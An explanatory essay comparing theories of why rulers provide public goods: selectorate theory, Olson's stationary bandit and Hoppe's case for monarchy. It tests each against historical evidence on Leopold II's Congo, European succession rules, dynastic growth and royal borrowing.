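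Supporters usually want both public goods and private rewards. In a mathematical version of the theory, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, let a supporter value g units of public goods and z coins of private reward at √g + √z. The leader buys each unit of public goods once, at price p, but pays the private reward to each of his W supporters, so the package costs him pg + Wz. With a fixed budget, the package that supporters like best spends a fraction W/(W + p) of the money on public goods. If a unit costs 1,000 coins, that is 1 percent of the budget for 10 supporters and 91 percent for 10,000.

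### Why the safest rulers may provide the least

A rival can offer the leader's supporters the entire budget to win them over, but he can't credibly promise to keep them on. Once he is settled in power, he will choose the W people he likes best from the whole selectorate, so someone who helped him to power has only a W/S chance of staying on.

Suppose the leader pays only in money. Let B be his yearly budget, z the yearly payment to each supporter, and d the weight a supporter gives to a coin next year compared with a coin this year. Staying loyal is worth z/(1 − d) to a supporter. Defecting is worth B/W this year, plus a W/S chance of receiving z in every later year. The two are equal when the leader spends this fraction of his budget on his supporters:

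Wz/B = (1 − d)/(1 − d × W/S).

He can keep the rest. The table uses the budget from the earlier example and a d of 0.9.

| Supporters he needs | Size of the selectorate | What a rival can offer each supporter this year | What the leader must spend to keep them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 100,000 coins | 182,000 coins |
| 10 | 20,000 | 100,000 coins | 100,000 coins |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | public goods worth 1,000 coins | 1,000,000 coins |

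In the second row, which resembles a dictatorship with rigged elections, a supporter who defects will almost certainly lose his place. He therefore accepts a tenth of what the rival offers. In the last row, the leader pays in public goods, which a defector will go on enjoying whoever governs. The leader has no way to make defection costly, so he has to match the rival's whole offer. (Enough cash to keep 10,000 people loyal would cost 1.8 million, which he doesn't have.)

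Patience also plays a different role in the formula than in Olson's theory. If supporters value next year's benefits at 95 percent of this year's, instead of 90 percent, the leader in the second row can keep their support for half as much. The longer they expect him to last, the more they stand to lose by deserting him and the less he has to give them.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore expect bad policy to help a leader with a small coalition stay in power, and they compared how long leaders lasted under good and bad policy. They counted policy as exceptionally good if the country stayed out of military conflict and its growth in income per person was in the top quarter worldwide. They counted it as exceptionally bad if the gap between the official and black-market prices of foreign currency was in the top quarter, since favoured people can profit from such a gap.

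| Coalition and policy | Half of leaders last at least | A quarter last at least | A tenth last at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, good policy | 4.5 years | 8 years | 12.5 years |
| Large, bad policy | 1.5 years | 4 years | 8 years |
| Small, good policy | 5 years | 8.5 years | 13.5 years |
| Small, bad policy | 4 years | 10 years | 19 years |

Leaders who needed many supporters tended to stay in office longer if their policies were good. For those who needed few, good policy helped slightly in the early years but was linked to shorter tenure later. The figures don't prove that corruption kept anyone in office, because a ruler who is already safe can let his friends profit at less risk. But they count against the idea that long-serving rulers governed well.

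A leader would also like to need fewer supporters. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith give the example of Saddam Hussein, who took over the Iraqi presidency on 16 July 1979. Six days later he gathered the country's leading officials and read out the names of 68 people he accused of a plot, which was probably fictional. Guards escorted them from the room, and the regime later executed 22 of them. The remaining officials cheered him vigorously once they realized they had survived. Supporters normally oppose a purge because none of them can be sure of surviving it, so a leader has to carry it out before they can act together. Myerson's captains could protect one another only because they had time to share what they knew.

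### One king, two countries

Leopold II was king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909. He also personally owned the Congo Free State, a territory in central Africa, from 1885 to 1908. In *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, Bueno de Mesquita (2007) treats his career as a nearly perfect natural experiment, because the same man ruled two countries at the same time under different institutions.

In Belgium, Leopold shared power with an elected parliament, though he twice removed cabinets whose policies he disliked. The country industrialized quickly under free trade. In 1886 Leopold supported a large programme of public works to relieve unemployment, and in 1889 he supported a law that banned the employment of children under twelve. He openly regretted that the constitution limited his power.

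In the Congo, Leopold relied on a private army called the Force Publique, which at its peak had about 400 European officers and fewer than 20,000 other men, most of them Africans. He set quotas for rubber, which the Congolese had to gather without pay. The army's men earned low salaries and depended on commissions for what they delivered. They beat, maimed and killed people who fell short, and cut off the hands of the dead as proof of how many supposed rebels they had killed. Estimates of the number of deaths run as high as ten million, though nobody had counted the population beforehand. Leopold built roads only where they helped to move rubber to market.

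The contrast shows that a good record at home can be poor evidence of what a ruler will do without constraints. The Congo is also hard to reconcile with the villager's view that a king looks after his country because he owns it. Leopold literally owned the Congo, kept it for 23 years, and depended on the labour of its people. His interest may have done so little for them partly because his agents didn't share it. Whatever Leopold's own time horizon was, his soldiers wanted to finish quickly and go home. A missionary reported a soldier's explanation that the commissioner had promised to shorten their service if they brought in plenty of hands.

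But the two countries differed in more than the size of the coalition. Leopold never visited the Congo. Its people were foreigners to him, and most Europeans then regarded them as inferior. In Belgium, parliament and the public could act against him, but news from the Congo took years to reach anyone who could stop him.

Bueno de Mesquita answers the objection about race by comparing Leopold with Mobutu Sese Seko, a Congolese officer who took power in 1965, abolished competitive elections and ruled for 32 years. As under Leopold, the ruler grew rich, most people stayed poor even by African standards, and torture was unusually common. This is good evidence that the Congo could be governed terribly without a racist foreigner in charge. It doesn't rule out that racism affected Leopold's conduct, and by Bueno de Mesquita's own figures Leopold was responsible for millions of deaths and Mobutu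 for hundreds of thousands.

The Belgian half of the comparison also fits the theory imperfectly. Early in Leopold's reign, only 137,000 of nearly six million Belgians could vote, and Belgium did not give the vote to all adult men until 1893. The law of 1889 therefore mostly protected the children of people who could not vote. Fear of unrest among those people may explain the law better than the size of the winning coalition does. Bueno de Mesquita also judges that conditions in the Congo improved significantly when Belgium's parliament took it over in 1908. The Congolese had no more say in choosing their rulers than before, but outsiders had learned of the atrocities and had pressed Leopold to give up the territory.

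### The dispute over the evidence

The four scholars who developed the theory tested it on dozens of outcomes, from literacy to corruption, in their 2003 book *The Logic of Political Survival*. They reported that coalition size mattered even after they allowed for how democratic a country was. Clarke and Stone showed in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2008) that this conclusion rested on a statistical mistake.

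Countries with large coalitions are usually democracies, so it is hard to tell which of the two improves an outcome such as literacy. Researchers usually put both into the same calculation, which estimates each one's effect only from the variation it doesn't share with the other. The four instead first removed from their democracy score everything that coalition size could predict, and used what was left as the control. This attributed all the shared variation to coalition size. Clarke and Stone proved that the resulting estimate for coalition size is exactly what it would be if democracy had been left out altogether.

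When Clarke and Stone corrected the calculations, 28 of the book's 70 estimates for coalition size lost statistical significance, and 5 became significant in the opposite direction. For instance, the book had linked larger coalitions to higher government spending, but the corrected estimate links them to lower spending. The book had also credited the largest coalitions with almost 13.5 extra years of life expectancy, more than four times the corrected estimate.

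In *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) accepted the criticism of the method but not the conclusion. They ran new tests that controlled for the elements of democracy other than coalition size. The estimate for coalition size was statistically significant and in the predicted direction for 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits. For 25 of the 31, coalition size explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy did.

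Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argued that a large coalition itself produces a free press, civil liberties and legal limits on leaders. If so, holding democracy constant hides part of a large coalition's effect. But if voters' habits or independent courts come first and also produce good policy, failing to hold democracy constant attributes their effects to coalition size. It is hard to tell which comes first from statistics on countries where all these things occur together.

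The early measure of coalition size made this worse, because it scored political institutions instead of counting supporters. It gave a country up to four points for features such as a civilian government, a competitive way of choosing the leader and stable rival parties, then divided the total by four. Singapore under Lee Kuan Yew scored 0.75, the same as India, but only 0.40 on the democracy scale. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest this may reflect wide support for Lee's government. But a leader can be popular without depending on everyone who likes him, so a measure that rises with popularity will make well-run dictatorships seem to support the theory.

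Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, built a replacement indicator from the Varieties of Democracy project's ratings, which Millemaci and colleagues also used. They tested how well it and eight standard indicators of regime type accounted for 30 measures of what governments provide. Theirs generally did better, including among democracies alone and among non-democracies alone. This makes it harder to attribute the result simply to the difference between democracy and dictatorship, but it doesn't establish that a larger coalition causes better policy.

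Some critics doubt that the idea applies to dictatorships at all. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* questions how useful the terms selectorate and winning coalition are where no effective rules govern how one leader replaces another. Bueno de Mesquita counts the Force Publique as Leopold's coalition in the Congo Free State, but the soldier whom the missionary quoted said he and his comrades would be killed if they failed to bring rubber. Most of these men were probably closer to forced labourers than to supporters Leopold had to please.

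Arena and Nicoletti (2014) raise a different objection in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*. They argue that the prediction about public goods follows only from peculiar modeling choices that the theory's basic assumptions don't justify. In their simpler models, leaders of more inclusive governments don't necessarily rely on public goods, but they may provide more club goods, which benefit everyone in a group but no one outside it. For example, a leader who needs the support of 10,000 farmers could win it with an irrigation scheme that doesn't benefit the towns.

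Arena and Nicoletti still think the size of the winning coalition matters. But if they are right, a large coalition protects its own members much more reliably than it protects everyone else. It would then resemble the ruling groups in McGuire and Olson's model whose share of market income is too small for them to spare outsiders.

### What happens as a ruler settles in

The original theory assumed that a new leader knows at once which supporters he wants to keep. In *Political Life Cycles* (2026), Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita assume that he comes to power with whoever will back him and learns only gradually whom he likes and trusts. Supporters hide any disloyalty, and he assures each of them of his favour until he replaces them. About a year after consolidating his rule in North Korea, Kim Jong-un ousted the uncle who had helped him to power. Six of the 21 ministers Fidel Castro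 appointed in 1959 were gone by the end of 1960.

Let a be the proportion of people whom the leader would trust if he knew them well, and let q be his chance in each period of recognizing a supporter he distrusts. After t periods, the proportion of his coalition whom he trusts is

a/(a + (1 − a)(1 − q)^t).

A supporter's yearly risk of dismissal is q times the proportion of supporters whom the leader doesn't trust. Suppose the leader would trust half the people available and each year sees through a fifth of the rest. The risk is then 10 percent at the start, 5 percent after five years and 2 percent after ten.

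At first, supporters doubt that they will keep their positions long enough to receive future rewards, so the leader has to reward them well immediately. Those who survive the early dismissals can expect to stay as long as he does. They become more loyal, so he can cut their rewards and still be safer than before. They also become more willing to suppress an uprising, which discourages the rest of the population from starting one. The leader had provided public goods partly to prevent an uprising, so he now has less reason to provide them. Total rewards fall, and private rewards make up a larger share of what remains.

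Melnick and colleagues tested this on 165 countries between 1970 and 2019. They measured public goods by how equally people with different politics can use public services, and private goods by corruption in the public sector. They also looked at freedom of assembly, which costs a government little money but helps its opponents organize. The table compares the estimated effect of nine more years under the same leader with that of enlarging the coalition from 0.4 to 0.8 on the new scale, which takes a country from the lowest quarter to above the middle. Effects are in standard deviations of each outcome.

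| Outcome | Much larger coalition | From a leader's first year to his tenth |
|---|---|---|
| All rewards together | up about 1 | down 0.13 |
| Equal access to public services | up 0.4 | down 0.1 |
| Private goods as a share of public and private goods | down 0.25 | up 0.1 |
| Freedom of assembly | up 1.2 | down 0.2 |

Press restrictions and the use of torture also increased with time in office, but a broader index of political terror showed no clear change. Melnick and colleagues conclude that leaders of both democracies and autocracies provide less the longer they stay in office, but that the type of government matters far more. They suggest this may be a reason for term limits, since each new leader would have to start by providing more.

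The results for freedom are more convincing than those for services. Comparing different leaders can mislead, because those who suppress opposition may last longer. Melnick and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, following each leader over time. The fall in freedom of assembly and the rise in torture remained statistically significant. The other changes were in the same direction but no longer significant, perhaps because the average leader stays only about four years. Spending on health, education and defence also tended to fall, but not significantly.

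The measure of public services also has a weakness, because a government can score well on it by giving everyone equally little. The ratings for services, corruption, assembly and torture come from the same project as the measure of coalition size. An expert who thinks well of a government may rate it highly on everything, which would exaggerate the effect of a large coalition.

### Where the theories conflict and where both can hold

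The life-cycle model leaves out Olson's reasons for restraint. Its leader maximizes his payoff one period at a time, so his time horizon plays no part, and public goods don't increase his revenue. The model therefore can't prove that a far-sighted ruler with an interest in his country's output would also provide less each year. The data challenge Olson more, since real leaders can look ahead and do live on taxes. But the study's figures suggest only that coalition size matters more than time in office, which is not quite the same as a long time horizon.

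The two theories disagree most directly about how a ruler's security affects his subjects. Olson expects a ruler to treat people better as his hold on power becomes safer. In selectorate theory, a dictator is safe because his few supporters would lose everything under a rival, and their loyalty lets him spend less on everyone. On this theory, subjects gain when he needs the support of more of them rather than when he becomes more secure.

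Yet both sets of incentives can operate on the same ruler. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's 2008 model, unlike the later one, allows public goods to raise tax revenue. When rivals are the only threat, its leader buys public goods up to the point where

price of the last unit = extra tax it brings in + W × m.

Here W is the number of supporters and m is the private payment that would please each of them as much as the last unit of public goods does. Suppose a road costs 1,000 coins and each supporter would be just as pleased with 5 coins. A ruler with 10 supporters builds the road only if it will bring in at least 950 coins in tax. A ruler with 100 supporters needs only 500 coins in tax, and a ruler with 200 needs none.

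If W shrinks towards zero, only the tax remains, and the ruler follows the same rule as the stationary bandit in McGuire and Olson's model. Olson's theory thus describes what a ruler provides purely for the sake of revenue, and selectorate theory describes what he adds because he needs people's support. A permanent ruler whom nobody could remove would have no winning coalition to satisfy, so he would have no reason to add anything. (The model takes the tax rate as given, so it doesn't cover how heavily he would tax.)

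Time horizons matter most for public goods that are slow to yield a return. In the 2008 model, a road raises revenue in the year the ruler pays for it, so he needs no patience to build it. A forest or a clean river may take decades to repay the cost. *Winning Coalition Size, State Capacity, and Time Horizons*, which applies selectorate theory to the environment, argues that a large coalition is not enough for such goods. The state must also be able to plan and carry out the work, and leaders with short horizons are unlikely to invest in it. An elected leader who needs millions of supporters but expects to leave office in four years may therefore neglect projects that a secure ruler with few supporters would find profitable.

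## Do hereditary monarchs look further ahead than elected politicians?

The economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe thinks short-sightedness affects nearly everything elected governments do. *The Political Economy of Monarchy and Democracy* (Hoppe, 1995) argues that a king looks after his country as an owner looks after an estate, while an elected politician uses it up like a tenant whose lease is about to end. Olson's Italian villager held the same view, and Hoppe supports it with an economic theory.

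### Owners and caretakers

Hoppe regards all taxation as theft and all rulers as selfish, so he asks only which kind of government steals least. In his account, a hereditary king owns his government. He adds what he takes to his family's estate, and he can leave both the estate and the right to tax to his heir. An elected politician is a caretaker who can use the government for a few years but doesn't own its capital value, which is what all its future income is worth today.

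Suppose a new tax would raise 12 million coins this year but drive away businesses that would have paid 1 million every year from next year on. To someone who discounts the future at 5 percent a year, that lost income is worth 20 million today. An owner would lose 20 million to gain 12 million, so he would not impose the tax. A politician with four more years in office would lose less than 4 million before he left, so he would gain from it. Hoppe concludes that a caretaker "has no interest in not ruining his country".

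Economists use "time preference" to mean how strongly someone prefers to have things sooner. Someone who would rather have 100 coins today than 104 next year, but would wait for 106, has a time preference of about 5 percent. Hoppe writes as if a longer planning horizon and a lower time preference were the same thing. But in the example, the owner and the politician have the same time preference, and they choose differently only because the politician will soon leave office.

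Hoppe also predicts that elected government makes its citizens less patient. He argues that people can protect themselves after a single robbery, for example by buying a better lock, but are not allowed to resist a tax collector who comes back every year, so they expect a lower return on anything they save or build. He blames the heavier taxes and welfare spending of democracies for lower saving, smaller families, more divorce and more crime. His argument about taxation almost reverses Olson's view that regular taxation is better than robbery because people can plan around it. But Hoppe is thinking of occasional crime in an orderly country, while Olson is thinking of a country with no order at all.

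Hoppe also argues that people resist a king's demands more than those of an elected government. Hardly anyone outside a royal family can hope to join it, so subjects see clearly that the king's gain is their loss. In a democracy anyone may hope to hold office, so people put up with more. This argument has little to do with foresight. If it is right, kings took less partly because they feared their subjects, as Tilly thought.

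Hoppe thinks monarchs exploit people too. Rather than restore monarchy, he would prefer to have no state at all, with private judges who compete for clients. Others, including the American blogger Curtis Yarvin, have drawn on his comparison to argue for putting government under a single owner.

### Olson's narrower case for dynasties

Hoppe cites Olson's 1993 essay in support, but Olson defended dynasties only as an improvement on other kinds of autocracy. A king who expects his son to succeed him, and cares about it, has a reason to think beyond his own death. A known heir also makes a fight over the throne less likely. Olson thought these advantages helped to explain why hereditary rule was so common, even though a king's son is almost certainly not the most talented person for the job.

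He did not extend the argument to democracies. He accepted that elected leaders may have even shorter horizons than the typical autocrat, and that democracies "lose a good deal of efficiency because of this". But he thought democratic courts, which outlast any leader, protect property and contracts better than a dynasty can.

### Does a king value his realm as an owner would?

An owner who can sell has a reason to care about income he will not live to collect, because a buyer will pay less for a damaged estate. Kings did sometimes sell territory. Charles II of England sold Dunkirk to France in 1662, and the Russian tsar sold Alaska to the United States in 1867. But there was no regular market in whole kingdoms, so a king could not learn from a market price how much a bad policy had cost him. Hoppe argues that caretakers can't calculate properly because government property has no market price,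 but the same objection applies to his kings.

A king who can't sell has to rely on his own reign and his heir's. The best figures on both come from *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell 2014), which studied 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Under primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits, the average reign lasted 21.6 years, and a son succeeded 56 percent of monarchs. The table applies these figures to the tax in the example, assuming that a king's chance of losing the throne, by death or otherwise, is the same every year.

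| Who decides on the tax | How much of the 20 million loss he counts |
|---|---|
| An owner who could sell at a price that reflected the loss | 20 million |
| A king who values his son's income as much as his own | about 14 million |
| A king who cares only about his own reign | about 10 million |
| A politician with four years left, if the revenue were his | about 3.5 million |

Hoppe is therefore right that a typical king has a longer personal horizon than a typical politician. Olson is right that an heir matters, since only the king who cares about his son turns down the 12 million. But even that king has a much shorter horizon than the owner Hoppe describes, because almost half the time his son doesn't inherit the throne.

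The comparison in the last row is also unfair to democracies. An elected politician in a country with working courts can't keep the tax revenue for himself, so he has less to gain from the new tax than the king does. He mainly wants votes, and many voters own houses, farms or shares. If buyers expect higher taxes or fewer jobs in a town, its houses lose value at once. Citizens therefore own some of the capital value that Hoppe says nobody in a democracy owns, and they can vote against a politician who destroys it.

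This protection is incomplete. Many voters own little, future generations cannot vote, and politicians can hide costs, for instance by promising pensions without setting money aside. Hoppe's argument is strongest for such policies, whose costs are delayed and hard to see.

However, Hoppe's conclusion that a king's exploitation would "tend to be low" doesn't follow from ownership. Even the permanently secure ruler in McGuire's model raises taxes to the rate that brings in the most revenue.

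### A person, a family and a state

A long reign doesn't make a person patient. Philip II of Spain ruled for more than forty years and left his throne to his son, yet he stopped payments on his debts four times, usually because he had wars to pay for. Heredity doesn't select for patience either, because an heir takes the throne whether or not he is prudent, while voters can at least look at a candidate's record.

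A ruling family can look further ahead than any of its members, but perhaps only if somebody can refuse the heir. In *The Logic of Hereditary Rule*, Besley and Reynal-Querol (2017) model a leader who must make some sacrifice to govern well and who wants his child to succeed him. An influential group, such as the nobles or the army, chooses the next leader. It will accept any child of a leader who governed well, but it will accept the child of one who governed badly only if it happens to like that child.

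Let B be what the succession is worth to the leader, c the cost of governing well, and q the chance that the group will like his child anyway. Good government raises the child's chance from q to certainty, so the leader governs well only if

(1 − q) × B ≥ c.

Suppose a leader values his child's succession at 100 and loses 30 by governing well, which would make the succession certain. If the child has a 60 percent chance anyway, governing well gains him 40, so he does it. If the chance is 80 percent, he gains only 20, so he doesn't. A leader whose child is certain to inherit gains nothing by governing well, though the model leaves out any wish to hand on a prosperous country. In this model dynasties behave well because they can lose the throne, whereas Hoppe's argument relies on a secure owner.

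A state can have a longer time horizon than the people who run it. Olson pointed out that people in secure democracies set up trusts for their great-grandchildren and foundations they expect to last indefinitely. They would be unlikely to do this if their property depended on the patience of whoever won the next election.

Political parties can also lengthen politicians' horizons. Younger members who hope to hold office in twenty years have a reason to stop an old leader from damaging the party's reputation. Lenders are another check. They charge more interest as soon as they expect trouble, so a politician who will leave next year faces some of the consequences of bad policy while still in office. These checks are weaker where parties are short-lived or lenders expect a bailout.

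### What happened when kings died

Succession was the weak point of monarchies. According to OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022), the death of a European monarch brought a period of insecurity that lasted until a successor had established himself, and civil and foreign wars often broke out. In a study of 1,513 European monarchs between 600 and 1800, described by the University of Cambridge, the criminologist Manuel Eisner found that murder accounted for 15 percent of their deaths, or about one murder for every hundred years of rule. The most common motive was to take the throne. The killings became rarer over the centuries.

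An autocrat who hasn't named an heir gives his supporters little reason to stay loyal as he ages, because they don't know who will reward them after he dies. If he does name one, the heir has a motive to get rid of him. The economist Gordon Tullock suggested that primogeniture eases both problems. Everyone knows who comes next, and a young son has time to wait, whereas a brother close to the ruler's age may die before his turn comes. Kokkonen and Sundell tested this by comparing three rules of succession.

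| How the crown passed | Monarchs deposed by enemies at home | Average reign | Average age gap between monarch and successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the eldest son | 16 percent | 21.6 years | 22 years |
| By election, usually among nobles | 49 percent | 12.4 years | 15 years |
| To the next brother | 57 percent | 9.1 years | 10 years |

The count of deposed monarchs includes those murdered by domestic enemies and those who died in civil wars. After adjusting for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state, Kokkonen and Sundell estimated that the risk of being deposed was about 63 percent lower under primogeniture than under election. It was about two-thirds lower when they looked only at changes within the same state. The within-state result makes it less likely that primogeniture was simply more common in calm countries, although kings may have introduced it when they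 were becoming more powerful.

Primogeniture also seems to have kept the peace. Opalo (2020), in *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*, quotes a later study by Kokkonen and Sundell of 28 states over 800 years. They looked at kings who died naturally, because a political crisis is unlikely to have caused such deaths. Civil war became substantially more likely after a succession, but these succession wars declined drastically when hereditary monarchies replaced elective ones. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* reports that, in a sample of 27 monarchies, primogeniture also went with fewer coups and longer-lasting dynasties.

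States that used primogeniture may also have lasted longer. Of the 19 that used it throughout the period Kokkonen and Sundell studied, ten survived to the end, and foreign enemies conquered only one, Mallorca. All eleven that kept to the other succession rules lost their independence, nine of them by conquest. But six of those eleven were in south-eastern Europe, within reach of the Ottoman armies, so the succession rule can hardly be the whole explanation.

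This evidence supports Olson's limited claim that autocracies do better with a clear heir. It gives less support to Hoppe, because it compares monarchies only with other monarchies. The "elections" in the table were usually contests within a royal family, and the losers could not count on a second chance. A modern prime minister will almost certainly lose office sooner than a king under primogeniture, but few people expect his departure to cause a war.

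A hereditary state's horizon also depends on whether the king has a son, because even a king as patient as Hoppe supposes could see his plans fail without one. Acharya and Lee, in *Path Dependence in European Development*, argue that a shortage of male heirs led distant relatives, nobles and foreigners to fight over the throne. The wars destroyed institutions and did lasting harm to the state. Nobles who expected such a war may also have been less willing to help build a strong state.

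### Do countries grow faster under hereditary leaders?

Besley and Reynal-Querol collected data on 2,097 leaders in 197 countries between 1874 and 2004. They counted a leader as hereditary if a parent or grandparent had also led the country, which was true of 6.4 percent. They then compared average yearly growth under different leaders according to how strongly institutions such as courts and legislatures limited them.

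| Leader | Growth where limits were weak | Growth where limits were strong |
|---|---|---|
| Hereditary | 1.9 percent | 1.5 percent |
| Not hereditary | 0.9 percent | 1.9 percent |

The difference in the right-hand column could easily be due to chance. The difference in the left-hand column is about one percentage point, and it rises to 1.8 points after adjusting for the year, the country and its starting income. It falls to 0.9 points for the period since 1960. Hereditary leaders with few limits on their power also protected property better, and their countries had better infrastructure, but tests of several other policies showed no clear effect.

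These are the best figures in favour of dynasties, and they fit Olson's theory. Hereditary leaders with a free hand stayed in office for nearly 12 years on average, compared with under 6 for other leaders with a free hand. But longer tenure explains only a small part of the advantage, which is still 1.5 points after controlling for tenure and the leader's age.

Countries grew as fast under non-hereditary leaders with strong limits on their power, nearly all of whom came to office democratically, as under hereditary leaders with weak limits. At best, then, a dynasty made up for the lack of a parliament and courts, so the figures are not evidence that monarchy beats democracy.

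Besley and Reynal-Querol also warn against reading their result as cause and effect, because dynasties were more likely to end after poor growth. When average growth over five years was one percentage point lower, the yearly chance that a dynasty would lose power was 2.6 percentage points higher, compared with an average chance of 4.7 percent. Their model predicts this, but it also means that the dynasties still in power tend to be the ones whose countries had grown.

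The figures begin in 1874, when the age of kings was nearly over. In a 1993 study of earlier centuries, the economists J. Bradford De Long and Andrei Shleifer used the growth of western European cities as a sign of prosperity. They estimated that a region under an absolutist prince lost about 100,000 city-dwellers a century relative to a region without one. Rich trading cities may have been better able to keep princes out, so wealth could explain some of the difference. But if absolute monarchs had looked after their countries like prudent owners, their cities should have grown at least as fast as neighbouring cities governed by merchants or parliaments.

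### The lottery of birth

A ruler also needs the ability to act on his long-term interests. In *History's Masters*, Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025) studied how much rulers' ability mattered in Europe between the tenth and eighteenth centuries. They covered 339 monarchs in 13 states, using ratings of each monarch's ability that the historian Frederick Adams Woods published in the early twentieth century.

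Woods may have rated kings as clever because their countries did well. To get around this, Ottinger and Voigtländer used differences in ability that came from inbreeding. Royal families often married relatives for generations without knowing that this could harm their children's minds, so some heirs were less able for reasons unrelated to the condition of the country. Carlos II of Spain, whose parents were uncle and niece, was as inbred as the child of a brother and sister.

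A monarch whose ability was one standard deviation higher enlarged his state's territory by about 16 percent during his reign, and its urban population by about 14 percent. Most of the urban increase came from taking over existing cities, because cities within the old borders did not grow faster. A king's success could therefore come at his neighbours' expense. But in the six states with usable figures, income per person also grew about 0.2 percentage points a year faster under the abler ruler.

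Where parliaments or other institutions placed substantial limits on the monarch, his ability made almost no difference, so the country gained less from a gifted king and lost less from a bad one. This weakens the case for unlimited hereditary rule. Dynasties may have looked further ahead than other autocrats on average, but a country that gave one king unlimited power also gave it to the next, however incapable he was.

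### Did kings tax and borrow with more care?

Hoppe's main historical evidence is that kings taxed lightly. He quotes the economic historian Carlo Cipolla, who doubted that European governments before the industrial age often took more than 5 to 8 percent of national income. In 1914 total government spending was still usually no more than 10 percent. It rose to between 20 and 30 percent after the First World War, when republics or parliamentary governments replaced most ruling monarchs, and reached about 50 percent by the mid-1970s.

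Low taxes may only mean that a king, like Rome's emperors, couldn't collect more. Hoppe's own figures suggest this, since Britain was the only western European country with an income tax until well into the nineteenth century.

A better comparison is between monarchies and republics at the same date, when they had similar means of collecting tax. Hoppe notes that France and Switzerland were republics before 1914, but he doesn't show that they taxed more than their neighbours. The one country he names as spending over 15 percent of national income was the German Empire, which had a ruling monarch. Switzerland adopted an income tax in 1916, after the monarchies of Austria and Sweden. Hoppe could reply that the spread of voting had already weakened the kings by then. That would help to explain Germany, but not why republics where all men could vote weren't taxing much more than monarchies.

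Democracies do spend far more today, and voters' demands are surely part of the reason. Hoppe says at least half of the money goes on welfare, including pensions and insurance against illness and unemployment. Although this money goes back to citizens, he counts it as exploitation because people have no choice about paying.

Debt would be a more direct test of foresight, since a ruler who borrows leaves his successors to repay. Hoppe argues that kings borrowed for wars and paid some of it back in peacetime. His example is Britain, whose debt fell during several periods of peace in the eighteenth century and then from £900 million in 1815 to under £700 million in 1914. But Hoppe describes Britain as the only major European monarchy before 1914 in which an elected parliament held supreme power, so his best example of careful borrowing comes from a government run by what he calls caretakers.

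He contrasts this with the rise in British debt from £7.9 billion in 1920 to more than £190 billion in 1987. These figures are not adjusted for inflation or economic growth. As a share of national income, British debt fell steeply between 1945 and the late 1980s.

Lenders risked their own money, so the interest rates they charged reflect how much they trusted each borrower. The economic historian S. R. Epstein and the political scientist David Stasavage have both compared what European governments paid to borrow in the centuries before 1800. City republics generally paid less than kings. Stasavage argues that this was because the merchants who lent the money also sat on the councils that decided whether to repay it. The republics' lower rates are evidence against the idea that lenders saw a king as the safest borrower because he owned his country. They don't show that voters are far-sighted,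 because these republics were oligarchies.

Hoppe uses interest rates differently, as a measure of a whole society's patience. The lowest rates on safe loans in Europe fell from about 8 percent in the thirteenth century to under 2.5 percent at the end of the nineteenth. He expected them to go on falling as people grew richer. When they didn't, he concluded that democracy had made people more short-sighted. But interest rates also depend on how much businesses and governments want to borrow, and on monetary policy. Rates have also moved against his theory since he wrote. In 2019 investors lent money to Germany's democratic government for ten years at a rate below zero.

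His last piece of evidence is war, which he says changed from a limited contest between kings into total war between peoples. Twentieth-century wars were deadlier, but industrial weapons were a large part of the reason. The First World War is also a poor example of royal foresight. In 1914 the emperors of Austria-Hungary, Germany and Russia all had heirs and belonged to dynasties that had ruled for centuries. They went to war that summer, and by the end of 1918 all three families had lost their thrones.

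## When does a ruler's interest turn against his subjects' prosperity?

Before the First World War, the emperors of Austria and Russia feared that economic progress would bring down their dynasties. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) recount in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* how Francis I, emperor of Austria until 1835, refused a plan for a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". Francis had inherited his throne and left it to his son, so he had the long time horizon that Olson thought good for subjects. A railway would probably also have brought him more tax, but a policy that makes people richer may also make them more likely to overthrow their ruler.

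### How much a safe ruler has to lose

Suppose a ruler cares only about his future income and is perfectly patient. If his removal risk, the chance that he loses power in a given year, is constant, power is worth his yearly income divided by that risk. A ruler who collects 10 million coins a year and has a removal risk of 5 percent can expect to rule for twenty years, so power is worth 200 million coins to him.

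Now suppose a reform would raise his income but add one percentage point to his risk of removal. The table shows how much his income must rise to make the reform worthwhile.

| Removal risk before the reform | Rise in income needed by a perfectly patient ruler | Rise needed if he discounts the future at 5 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 100 percent | 17 percent |
| 5 percent | 20 percent | 10 percent |
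| 20 percent | 5 percent | 4 percent |
| 50 percent | 2 percent | 2 percent |

The ruler in the first row expects to rule for a century, and the reform would cut that to fifty years, so his income must double to make the reform worthwhile. The ruler in the last row will probably fall soon whatever he does, so he has little reason to refuse the extra money. Fairly secure rulers therefore have the most to lose from a risky reform. Patience makes them even more cautious, whereas it made the ruler in the earlier example more willing to leave a mill with its owner.

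A ruler whom nothing could remove would not fear losing power through reform. But a ruler may be safe only because nothing in his country changes. If a reform raised his risk of removal from zero to 1 percent a year, he could expect to rule for about a century instead of forever. If he were perfectly patient, no rise in income could make up for that.

The pattern in the table depends on the reform adding the same number of percentage points to every ruler's risk. If the reform instead raised each ruler's risk by 10 percent of its original level, every ruler would need 10 percent more income. A reform can also make a ruler safer by making his subjects more content.

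### Rulers who did not want roads

Robinson argued in *When is a State Predatory?* (2001) that a road helps farmers reach a market but also helps them organize against the government. In his model, a ruling group pays for public investment and receives a fixed share of the country's output. Each investment also raises the chance that outsiders will take power, in which case the two groups swap shares.

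Suppose the ruling group receives 60 percent of output, and a road that costs 100 coins would add 250 to output. The group's share of the gain is 150, so it would build the road if doing so didn't threaten its power. But if losing power would cost the group 5,000 and the road makes this 2 percentage points more likely, the road also brings an expected loss of 100. Its total cost to the group is then 200, which exceeds the gain of 150, so the group doesn't build it.

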